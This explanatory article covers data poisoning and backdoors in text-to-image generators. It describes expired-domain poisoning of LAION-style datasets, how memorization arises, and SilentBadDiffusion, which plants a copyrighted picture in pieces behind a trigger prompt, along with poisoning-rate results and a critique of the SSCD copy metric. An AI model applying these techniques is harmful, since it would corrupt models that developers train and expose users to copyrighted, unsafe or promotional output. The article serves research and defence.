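# Poisoning image generators to emit copyrighted, unsafe or promotional content

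## How image generators learn, and where outsiders can plant training images

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Google's Imagen, draws a picture from a written description called the prompt. Companies and research groups train these generators on enormous numbers of captioned pictures, mostly taken from the public web, and nobody could check them all by hand. Someone who gets their own pictures into that collection can change what the trained generator draws. Security researchers call this data poisoning. After a careful attack, the generator still draws good pictures, but some contain something the attacker wanted and the user never asked for, such as a copyrighted picture, a hateful or explicit image, or a company's logo.

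Poisoning attacks predate image generators. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists earlier cases in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, including Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and several campaigns that sent Gmail's spam filter millions of emails to mislead it. Those systems kept learning from new input after release, which image generators usually don't do, so an attacker has to tamper with the training images before release or with the files that people later load into the model.

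### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then make new pictures from pure noise.

Training begins with an image encoder, which compresses each picture. According to the model description on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers for each remaining position. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, which is 786,432 numbers, becomes a block of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, called the latent image. The compression mostly discards fine detail that the eye hardly registers, and training on the smaller block takes far less computation. A text encoder turns the caption into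 vectors, which are rows of numbers that represent its meaning.

The training program then adds random noise to the latent image, sometimes a trace, sometimes so much that almost nothing of the picture remains. The main network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption vectors, and has to predict the noise. The caption reaches its inner layers through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the picture draw on the words that matter for it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make this quantity small:

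L = E [ ‖ ε − εθ(zₜ, t, c) ‖² ]

Here ε is the noise the program added, zₜ is the latent image with that noise in it, t is the noise level, and c is the encoded caption. εθ(zₜ, t, c) is the noise predicted by the network, whose weights are θ. The double bars with the square mean that the predicted noise is subtracted from the true noise, number by number, and the differences are squared and added up. E means that the loss is the average of this sum over all training pictures with their captions, random draws of noise, and noise levels.

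To generate a new image, the program starts from random noise. The network predicts the noise, guided by the user's prompt, and the program removes part of it. After many repetitions of these two steps, a decoder expands the clean latent into a full picture.

The formula applies in the same way to honest and planted examples. Each captioned picture shifts the weights slightly towards predictions that would restore that picture under that caption. A planted picture therefore takes effect under prompts that resemble its caption. The size of its effect depends less on the size of the whole collection than one might expect, because only pictures with similar captions compete with it directly.

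### Fine-tuning, personalization and LoRA

Few people can afford to train an image generator from scratch. Most fine-tune one instead, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of pictures, with the same loss. Fine-tuning on a handful of pictures of one subject or style is called personalization.

The best-known method is *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022). It takes three to five photographs of a subject, such as one particular dog, and captions each with a rare string of characters followed by the word "dog". It then trains all layers of the model on them. The rare string has hardly any meaning in the model beforehand, so it can become the name of that dog. The training can also make the model draw this dog whenever a prompt mentions any dog. To counter this, *DreamBooth* adds a second term to the loss, which trains the model at the same time on pictures of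 ordinary dogs that the model generated before fine-tuning. The whole process took about five minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor.

Textual inversion changes much less. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) froze the generator's weights and trained only one new word vector, optimising it so that the model would reconstruct three to five example pictures as closely as possible. The vector is tiny and does no damage to the rest of the model, but it can only produce what the model is already able to draw. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people which method kept closer to the subject, 68% of the answers favoured DreamBooth and 22% textual inversion.

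LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, lies between these two and has become the usual format for sharing. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. A layer of a neural network contains a large table of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two narrow tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted layer uses

W + αBA

where α is a number that sets the strength of the change. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. With B at 1,000 by 4 and A at 4 by 1,000, LoRA adjusts 8,000, under one per cent. Hu and colleagues cut the file that they had to store for each new task of the language model GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes in this way. The bet behind the method is that a new task needs only a simple change to the weights, simple enough for two thin tables to express, and for pictures this works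 well. The resulting file, the LoRA adapter, often takes up between 2 and 200 megabytes, according to Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*. A user loads it into a base model, turns α up or down, and can add several adapters to the same model at once.

### Pictures listed by address

The largest public training sets link to pictures instead of storing them, for reasons that include storage cost, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of about five billion web addresses, each with a caption. Anyone training on the list must download the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was compiled. CompVis, the group that released Stable Diffusion, trained the model's first version on the English part of LAION-5B and then on a subset of 170 million high-resolution pictures, according to its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The developers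 of Midjourney and Imagen also disclosed training on parts of the collection, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) exploits the gap between listing and downloading. Web domains often expire, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner can serve any picture at the old address, and every later download of the dataset collects it under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, kept the expired ones that a registrar was offering for sale, and ranked them by pictures per dollar. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, some 40,000 pictures, or the same share of COYO-700M, another large list. For $1,000, they put the share at 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, though a table in the same paper gives slightly lower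 figures. Older lists are more exposed, but even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of it was for sale at that price, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

To see whether anybody still downloads such lists, they bought six domains per dataset, served only error messages, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The attacker in this scheme controls the pictures but not their captions, though they can choose which domains to buy based on the captions of the pictures hosted there. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. They then trained a CLIP model, which matches pictures with texts, on that copy. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category in 60% of attempts, and in a second test it marked a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90%.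 The experiment shows that pictures planted this way can reach a training run and change its result, but because CLIP does not generate images, it does not show how many it would take to change a generator's output. The researchers found no one who had actually used the attack. The suspicious domain they could check most closely belonged to a speculator who served advertisements.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel does. The most popular download tool gained an option to compare fingerprints and discard pictures that don't match. Using it stops the attack completely, but can also discard most of a dataset. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched, because websites routinely resize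 and re-encode their pictures. A developer in a hurry might therefore leave the option off, and three large datasets released after the warning had no picture hashes at all.

LAION-5B went offline in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among its links, and returned in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. Its makers removed 2,236 links, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reported, but it is still a list of links, and domains keep expiring. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoided the problem by storing the pictures themselves, which was possible because no one holds copyright in them. Other datasets consist of links partly because their makers fear infringing copyright, yet those links would let a stranger plant a copyrighted picture.

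Carlini and colleagues could treat the caption as fixed because it was stored in the list, but captions have since become less secure. Developers now commonly have a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words, write new, longer captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies pictures altered to make that program write false captions. The developer still decides which list to use, whether to check hashes, what to filter out and how to run the training, but can no longer treat a machine-written caption as independent evidence of what the picture contains.

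### Shared datasets and shared model files

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, which helps the attacker. To poison one per cent of the data, an attacker needs about four million pictures for LAION-400M but only ten for a fine-tuning set of 1,000. Someone who publishes such a set, or contributes to one, also writes the captions, so they don't need to find domains with suitable text. The person who downloads the set still controls the base model and the training, and could in principle look at every picture, but doing so catches only clumsy attacks. *The Alignment Illusion*, a 2025 study of poisoned image generators, distinguishes planted examples whose caption contradicts the picture, which filters tend to catch, from those whose caption matches it. A reviewer who compares each picture with its caption will find nothing wrong with the matching examples.

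A victim who downloads a shared model file never sees the training data. The attacker trains an adapter, or a complete set of weights known as a checkpoint, and uploads it with a description and attractive preview pictures. Chen and colleagues cite a case study in which one site, Civitai, trained 868,069 adapters a month. They found that platforms inspect the previews and text but have no tools to search the weights for hidden behaviour, and that users choose by previews, ratings and download counts. The user of an adapter still picks the base model, the strength α, the other adapters to combine it with, and the prompt. The attacker knows none of these in advance, which makes an adapter harder to poison reliably, although Chen and colleagues managed it. The user of a poisoned checkpoint controls less, because the attacker also supplies the base model. NIST notes that behaviour planted in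 a ready-made model can survive further fine-tuning by the people who download it.

### Poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, which helps separate terms that news reports often confuse. In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training examples. In model poisoning, which covers the doctored adapter, the attacker controls the weights. A jailbreak requires neither, because the attacker is a user who wants forbidden output and writes a prompt that gets the model past its safety restrictions. In a poisoning attack, the user may have typed something innocent. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, by Wu, Yu and colleagues, gives "a photo of a cat" as an example of a prompt that can yield an unsafe image once someone has tampered with the model.

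Poisoning can install a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word, phrase or other condition, called the trigger, appears. Testers who do not know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour. (Civitai also uses "trigger word" in a harmless sense, for the word that activates an adapter's advertised style.) Trigger-free attacks take effect under ordinary prompts, which exposes more users to the planted content but also gives more people a chance to notice it.

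Some poisoning makes a model draw the wrong thing rather than planting particular content. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used fewer than 100 altered samples to make a model draw, for example, a cow when prompted for a car.

Planted content comes in three kinds, which differ in how easily a victim would notice them. A hateful or explicit image in answer to a harmless prompt is obvious to whoever sees it, so the attacker either hides it behind a trigger or accepts that users will complain. A logo on a coffee cup or shop front can pass for decoration because the picture is otherwise what the user asked for, and the attacker profits only if nobody objects. A copyrighted picture is harder still to spot, because a user who has never seen the original has no reason to suspect a copy. It is also the hardest for the model to produce, because the output has to come close to one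 particular picture, while an advertiser can use any recognisable version of a logo. The attacker must therefore cause memorization, in which the model reproduces a training picture closely enough for someone to recognise it.

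## Why image generators reproduce some training images

Image generators memorize some training pictures even without an attack. To make a generator copy a chosen picture, an attacker has to recreate the conditions under which this happens by accident. Most research on those conditions goes back to a set of experiments from 2023.

### Extracting pictures from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using only text prompts. They expected repeated pictures to be the easiest to recover, so they searched the roughly 160 million training pictures for near-duplicates. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most repeated pictures and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all.

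There were too many images to check by eye, so a program searched them for signs of copying. A generator normally turns different starting noise into different pictures, so the program flagged a probable copy when at least ten of the 500 images for a caption were nearly identical. A plain pixel comparison wrongly matched different pictures that shared a grey background, so the program cut each image into 16 tiles and judged each pair by the tiles that differed most.

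Of the flagged images, 94 matched a training picture within a strict pixel distance, and a manual check of the 1,000 most likely candidates found 13 more (the paper gives the total as 109). A recognisable image of Barack Obama did not count because it did not closely match any single training photograph. About 58% of the copies showed a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. About a third carried an explicit notice restricting reuse. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, which is only about one in a million training examples. The search began with repeated pictures, so it cannot show that a picture needs that many copies to be reproduced.

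Imagen, which has 2 billion weights to Stable Diffusion's 890 million, reproduced training images more often. It reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most repeated training images and 3 of the 500 that least resembled the rest of its training set, each of which appeared there only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 similarly unusual images.

The paper is often cited for extracting "over a thousand" training images. Most of those came from 16 small models that don't use captions, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs. Those models generated a million images, from which 1,280 training images were extracted. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, says the thousand came from text-to-image models, which makes the number extracted from those models look several times larger than it was.

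### The best possible denoiser copies

Predicting the noise in a picture amounts to guessing the clean picture underneath. For a finite training set there is an exact formula for the guess that makes the loss as small as possible. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, give it in a form that counts repeats:

D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

wᵢ = mᵢ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

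Here y is the noisy picture, σ is the strength of the noise, xᵢ is one of the distinct training pictures and mᵢ is the number of times it occurs. The guess D(y) is a weighted average of all the training pictures. The weights wᵢ add up to one, fall steeply as xᵢ gets farther from y, and grow in proportion to mᵢ.

Suppose that y is equally far from two training pictures and that one of them occurs 100 times. The exponential terms cancel, leaving weights of 100/101 and 1/101, so the guess is 99% the repeated picture. Generation then moves y towards that guess, and so closer to the repeated picture, which raises that picture's weight further. For the two weights to be equal, y's squared distance from the single picture would have to be smaller than its squared distance from the repeated one by 2σ² ln 100, or about 9.2σ². This gap is large when the noise is strong and very small when it is weak,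 so repeats matter most in the early steps, before the outcome is settled.

López Amado and colleagues tested how a network responds to repeated training images by adding duplicates to CIFAR-10. They chose 64 pictures, eight for each of eight repeat counts (2, 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800), which brought the training set to 62,616 examples. They then trained a network of 50 million weights on it, without captions. Of 50,000 generated images, 16,605 were copies of the repeated pictures, which made up a fifth of the training examples but a third of the output. The other generated images remained good, with an FID of 4.70, against 3.90 for a public model of the same design trained without the repeats. FID measures the distance between generated and real pictures as groups, and lower is better. Including the copies raised it to 26.46.

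The same team measured how strongly the network had memorized each picture. They ran the network on the clean picture as though the picture contained a set amount of noise, then repeatedly fed the output back in. A memorized picture stays unchanged, while an ordinary one gradually blurs. The median picture with one copy in the training data stayed unchanged up to a noise level of 0.14, about the same as pictures the network had never seen. That level rose to 1.04 with eight copies, but only to 1.43 with 800. A few copies are enough for the network to store a picture separately, and further copies mainly make the network draw it more often.

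In a related test with about 11,500 training examples, pictures with four copies or fewer almost never appeared among 100,000 generated images, while every picture with 16 or more did. Some of the added pictures were coloured digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The network stored 8 of 12 such digits from a single copy but did not generate them. An unusual picture is easy to store, but the network is unlikely to generate it without repeated copies or a prompt that points to it.

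### Training length and the number of pictures

The best possible denoiser would only copy its training images, yet most generated images are new. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this to the length of training. They trained small networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. The networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000.

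The function that copies perfectly is jagged, with an abrupt change around every training picture. Neural networks learn smooth functions first and fit jagged ones only after long training, and the more pictures there are, the longer this takes. A developer who stops in between gets good new images and hardly any copies. The delay is not simply a matter of showing each picture less often, because networks with larger training sets began copying later even when every picture had had the same number of showings. (This concerns passes over the data. It is no evidence against the effect of duplicates within the set.)

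López Amado and colleagues saw the same pattern in CIFAR-10. With the same training budget, between 52% and 100% of the images generated by networks trained on 100 or 500 pictures were copies. Training on 2,000 pictures led to 4 copies in 50,000 generated images, and training on 10,000 or more led to none. Fine-tuning sets are often at the small end of that range, but fine-tuning starts from an already trained model, while these networks were trained from scratch.

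A huge dataset can still have few examples of some kinds of picture. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified two-layer network can store individual examples where data are sparse and learn general patterns where they are plentiful, and that uneven data lead it to do both at once. A picture with few similar ones in the dataset therefore has little protection from being stored, even if the dataset lists five billion pictures.

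### Captions, padding and guidance

In a model with captions, the prompt determines which pictures count as neighbours. López Amado and colleagues show that a caption, like a repeat count, changes only the weights in the formula above. A caption spreads the weight over all the pictures it fits, so if it fits only one picture rather than thousands, that picture gets nearly all the weight. This agrees with an earlier finding by Somepalli and colleagues that very specific captions are a major cause of copying.

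Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced how a prompt leads the model to reproduce a memorized image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes prompts of exactly 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads shorter ones by repeating the end-of-text marker. Its text encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to summarize the whole text only in the vector at that marker. A short prompt therefore reaches the image network as a few word vectors followed by dozens of near-identical summaries.

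Kim and No collected 458 prompts that reliably reproduced a training picture and blanked out parts of the encoded text. They compared the results with the original outputs using the SSCD score, an automated measure of how closely one picture copies another; researchers often treat a score above 0.5 as a copy. Blanking the words left a score of 0.42, while blanking the padding brought it down to 0.07. When they padded prompts with exclamation marks instead, the score fell to 0.14, with image quality almost unchanged. Kim and No also attribute the rarity of exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2.1 more to a change of padding than to deduplication. Their experiment is good evidence about how a prompt leads to a copied picture, but it doesn't explain why the network stored those pictures and not others.

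Guidance strength adds to the effect. At each denoising step the program obtains one guess at the clean picture with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

guided guess = g × (guess with prompt) + (1 − g) × (guess without prompt)

The guidance strength g is greater than 1, and a higher value makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out the consequence for a memorized picture x*. At the first step there is only noise to go on, so the best guess without the prompt is the average of all training pictures, μ. With the prompt, the guess is already close to x*. The guided guess is then

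μ + g(x* − μ)

so guidance multiplies whatever sets the memorized picture apart from the average by g. The result goes into the next step, where it can influence even the guess made without the prompt. If both guesses arrive at x* by the last step, so does the image. This is a proof about idealised predictions, and it does not tell a user how many more copies to expect at a higher setting.

### Do stronger models copy more?

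Nasr and colleagues feared that better image generators may memorise more of their training images. They tested their CIFAR-10 models at intervals during training. As image quality improved, the share of training pictures they could identify as such rose from 7% to nearly all, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But training time increased along with quality, so this test can't separate their effects, and recognising a training picture is much easier than getting the model to reproduce it. The comparison of Imagen with Stable Diffusion can't isolate one cause either. Imagen was larger, but it also trained for longer and on fewer pictures, and Nasr and colleagues name all three as possible causes of the difference.

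Bonnaire and colleagues varied only the size of the network, from 1 to 16 million weights. Larger networks began copying sooner, but they also began drawing good pictures sooner, in the same proportion. If training had stopped as soon as the pictures were good, networks of every size would have needed about the same number of training pictures to avoid copying. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss of a model that stores as many examples as it has room for with the loss of one that has learned the underlying pattern. On synthetic data, trained models switched to copying at about the size where storing examples gave the lower loss. That size depends on the number of examples and the complexity of the pattern, so a large model with plenty of data may well copy less than a small one with little.

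LoRA adapters also vary in size, depending on their rank, which is the shared inner dimension of the two thin tables (4 in the earlier example). *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a higher rank meant stronger memorization.

A model that is good at combining concepts from a detailed description might assemble something close to a protected picture from parts it learned separately, without having stored the whole picture. These experiments on size and training time do not measure that skill, so they cannot rule out that better models are easier to exploit in this way.

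The evidence also comes mainly from old or small models. The 2025 and 2026 studies described here used Stable Diffusion 1.4, adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, and small research networks. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that researchers had not yet systematically tested for memorization in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both released in 2024. The figure of 109 pictures is therefore a poor guide to the leading generators of late 2026, which may copy training images more or less often.

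### Deduplication and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to remove repeated pictures before training, including near-duplicates as well as identical files. Nasr and colleagues found near-duplicates by comparing CLIP's numerical summaries of the pictures. Where repeats are the cause, removing them should help a great deal. The pictures that López Amado and colleagues could recover from a public CIFAR-10 model all belonged to clusters of near-duplicates.

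Training only on unique examples does not guarantee that a model won't copy them, though. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models mostly on unique artificial strings built by fixed rules, and the models still copied some. The first strings to reappear were those made of common parts. This seems to conflict with the results for the coloured digits and for the three unusual, one-off images that Imagen reproduced. Part of the difference may be that López Amado and colleagues measured what the network retains, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues counted what it generates. Imagen did generate its unusual images, but from their own captions, which single out a picture in a way that random sampling does not.

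Small fine-tuning sets are harder to protect. Yu and colleagues trained adapters for two base models on Pokémon drawings and celebrity faces, and measured SSCD scores between 0.74 and 0.93. Deduplication lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.65, still above the usual threshold for a copy. Differential privacy, which limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds noise to the training updates, gave scores of 0.60 to 0.70 and less attractive images. A method that alters guidance helped with the faces but made the drawings slightly worse. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a way to recover training images from fine-tuned checkpoints shared online, and notes that remedies that discard data are poorly suited to personalization because it has so little data to begin with.

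Yu and colleagues propose a filter for people who have the finished adapter but not its training data. It splits the adapter's weight change into separate directions. They found most of the memorized content in directions that have little in common with the base model's main directions, so the filter weakens those. The milder version of the filter lowered the scores to between 0.52 and 0.68, about as far as deduplication did.

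### What a poisoner can use

Repeating an image in the training data is the most direct way to get a model to reproduce it, and surprisingly little repetition is needed when images have captions. In López Amado and colleagues' test without captions, a picture began to appear at about eight copies in 11,500 examples, or 700 in a million. Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned images, copied pictures that made up about one in a million. The two models differ in many other ways, but a gap that wide fits the idea that a caption removes most of the competition from other images. The drawback of repetition is that deduplication finds identical copies.

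Giving a training picture a distinctive caption makes an image generator more likely to reproduce it, as adding many copies would, but the picture then appears only when a user types something similar to the caption. An attacker who wants to reach ordinary users therefore needs a caption that people will type and that few other training pictures share.

Whether a generator reproduces a training picture may depend more on how few other pictures resemble it than on how many copies of it there are. In the networks López Amado and colleagues trained, doubling a picture's distance from the rest of the data multiplied the noise it could withstand by about 4.3, while doubling its copies multiplied it by 1.5. An attacker can't remove pictures from LAION-5B, but can choose a subject it covers poorly or publish a fine-tuning set of a few hundred pictures in which nothing else resembles the target.

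## Planting a copyrighted picture in pieces

Deduplication can remove repeated copies of a picture from training data, and anyone who later searches the data will find any that remain. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that avoids both problems by never planting the whole picture. It cuts the picture into parts, hides each part in a couple of dozen other pictures, and relies on the trained model to reassemble the parts when a prompt names them all.

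The attacker in this scenario is a copyright owner who wants money. The owner plants pieces of a picture, waits for a company to train a model on them, gets the model to reproduce the picture, and sues. A court may be unsympathetic to an owner who planted the evidence, but the experiments test only whether the model can learn to copy in this way. The owner has some advantages over other attackers. They can choose whichever of their pictures suits the method best, try as many prompts as they like, and stop as soon as they have an output good enough to use as evidence.

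Wang and colleagues also require that the model has never trained on the picture itself, because a model that had might reproduce it without any attack. The model must still produce normal images for other prompts. The attack is therefore a backdoor, and its trigger looks like an ordinary, rather long description.

### How the parts go in

GPT-4V, a language model that accepts pictures, lists the main elements of the copyrighted picture and describes each in a short phrase. For a painting of a lighthouse keeper in a yellow oilskin coat who holds a brass lantern, one phrase might be "brass lantern". Wang and colleagues' test pictures yielded just under five elements each on average. One program then locates each element in the picture, and another cuts it out along its outline.

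Next, a language model writes a caption for an unrelated picture that includes the phrase word for word. An inpainting model, an image generator that fills in missing areas, paints a new scene around the cut-out to match the caption. The lantern might appear on a market stall, for example. The attacker repeats this for every element, using new captions and scenes. Finally, a copy detector compares each finished picture with the original, and the attacker replaces any that are too similar.

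No picture occurs twice, so deduplication removes none of them, and every caption describes its picture correctly. Only the pairing of a phrase with a particular cut-out repeats. During training, the model predicts the noise more accurately if it learns to associate "brass lantern" with the lantern in the cut-out. A prompt that lists all the phrases then makes the model generate all the parts.

None of the planted pictures shows the parts together, but Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *CopyrightShield*, a study of how to defend against the attack, that each part fills roughly the same region in those pictures as in the finished copy. The model can thus learn a part's position along with its appearance. When the researchers changed the orientation of the parts from picture to picture and kept the prompt the same, the model no longer memorized them.

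Wang and colleagues state the attacker's aim as two conditions:

F(M(yᵗ), xᵗ) > δ

F(x, xᵗ) < τ for every planted picture x

Here xᵗ is the protected picture, yᵗ is the trigger prompt, M is the model after training on the clean and planted pictures together, and F measures how similar two pictures are. The first condition requires the output to resemble the protected picture closely enough to count as a copy, with the threshold δ set at 0.5. The second limits how closely any planted picture may resemble the protected one. Its threshold τ is slightly below the score of the most similar picture in the clean data, so every planted picture looks less like the original than at least one clean picture does.

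Both conditions compare whole pictures. But each planted picture still contains a piece of the original, so a reviewer who had the original might recognise the lantern.

### How often the model reassembles the picture

The experiments simulate two kinds of victim. One fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on a public set of about 840 captioned Pokémon pictures, and the target is a Pokémon that Wang and colleagues removed from the set beforehand. The other continues training on general web pictures, and the target is an image made with Midjourney. For each scenario, they chose 20 targets and attacked them one at a time, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100 passes through the data. They then generated 100 images per target with the trigger prompt and measured the share that scored above 0.5 for similarity to the original. They call this share the copyright infringement rate (CIR), although it is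 a laboratory measure and not a legal finding.

When planted pictures made up 5% of the training data, the CIR was 9% for the Pokémon targets and 17% for the Midjourney targets. At 10% it rose to 33% and 48%, and at 15% to 37% and 55%. The planted pictures seem to be the cause, because the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed to reproduce a Pokémon target from the same trigger prompt or from prompts that another program had optimised for the purpose. Under ordinary prompts, the poisoned models scored about as well on image quality as models fine-tuned on clean data, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would not notice the poisoning.

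Ten per cent is a large share, though an attacker who publishes a small fine-tuning set could reach it. Wang and colleagues also made the attack harder in two ways, both with Midjourney targets. They kept the planted pictures at 118 on average and enlarged the clean data, and they kept the clean data at 10,000 pictures and planted only some of the 118. Sorted by the planted share, the two sets of results fall into one sequence:

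| Planted pictures | Clean pictures | Planted share | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

In this range, the share of planted pictures matters more than their number. Planting 118 pictures among 30,000 worked hardly better than planting 36 among 10,000, which is a similar share. This is a little surprising, because planted pictures compete mainly with pictures that have similar captions. The share probably matters because the attack uses everyday phrases. A bigger collection contains more pictures of lanterns and coats, and each one weakens the phrase's link to the attacker's version.

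The hardest case that still worked was 118 pictures among 60,000. A CIR of 1.13% means that 100 tries yield about one copy. If all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one copy in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0113)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68

or 68%, and 300 tries would raise it to about 97%. But the 1.13% is an average over 20 targets, some of which may be much easier than others. It corresponds to about 23 copies in 2,000 images. If two of the targets had produced all of them, an attacker with any of the other 18 would have got nothing in 100 tries. On the other hand, a real attacker would choose an easy target, so the average may also understate the danger.

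Poisoning 0.2% of the 170 million high-resolution pictures used to train Stable Diffusion's first version would take 340,000 pictures, all for a single target. Training on a web-scale dataset like this also makes far fewer than 100 passes over the data. The table doesn't cover these conditions, but the trend is unfavorable to the attacker.

Captions are a further obstacle. In the attack Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker uses the expired web domains that Carlini and colleagues studied. They concede in an appendix that captions are harder to alter than pictures, because a developer may have downloaded the captions long before the attack. This is a serious problem because the attack only works if a particular phrase accompanies a particular part of the picture. Publishing a fine-tuning set with its captions included looks much more practical for the attacker.

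### What a score of 0.5 means

All these rates depend on the copy detector, SSCD, and on the decision to count anything above 0.5 as a copy. SSCD stands for self-supervised copy detection. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, built it at Meta so that moderators who had removed a picture once would not have to judge it again every time somebody re-uploaded it. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, scaled so that the list, taken as a vector, has length 1. The score for two pictures is the product of their lists, number by number, added up:

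s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0. To train the network, Pizzi and colleagues altered pictures as users do, by cropping, blurring and recompressing them or pasting text and emoji on top. The network learned to give similar lists to versions of the same picture and dissimilar lists to different pictures.

SSCD's developers count two pictures as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source, as a photograph and a screenshot of it do. They built SSCD for the first stage of a search, to draw up a shortlist that a second program then verifies. Studies of image generators instead use it on pictures that a generator has redrawn from its weights, usually without a second check.

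The cut-off of 0.5 is looser than the one in the software's documentation. According to *sscd copy detection*, the developers' notes on the code, 90% of pairs that score above 0.75 on their benchmark are copies, using the same version of the network as Wang and colleagues. The 0.5 cut-off comes from Somepalli and colleagues' studies of copying in diffusion models. Wang and colleagues supported it by showing pictures with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 next to an original.

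Majhi and Bagchi (2026) later tested the 0.5 cut-off in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, using 61 training pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is known to reproduce. For 39 of them, at least one image generated from the matching prompts scored above 0.5, and the rule missed the other 22. Only one of 2,365 control images, each generated from the caption of a different picture that the model had not memorized, scored above 0.5 against its picture. For general web pictures, a high score is therefore good evidence of copying, but a low score is only weak evidence against it. Majhi and Bagchi object that the rule comes with no error rate. When they ranked each picture's best score against the best scores of controls with the same number of tries, they could identify about 46 of the 61 at a stated error rate.

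Pokémon are a harder case because they are all drawn in much the same style. Wang and colleagues compared 400 of the pictures with the rest of the set, and each picture's closest match scored 0.49 on average. Two different Pokémon can therefore score very close to the cut-off, and some pairs probably exceed it. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) warns that SSCD tends to give false alarms when textual similarity between a generated and a real picture is high, which is relevant here because the prompt describes the target.

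Wang and colleagues show sample pictures from models fine-tuned on clean Pokémon data and given the trigger prompts, but they don't report a CIR for these models, which is needed as a control. False alarms may account for part of the Pokémon result, but they can't account for most of it, since the CIR was only 9% with 5% planted and rose to 37% with 15%. The Midjourney result is better supported, because the attack with six planted pictures gave a CIR of zero.

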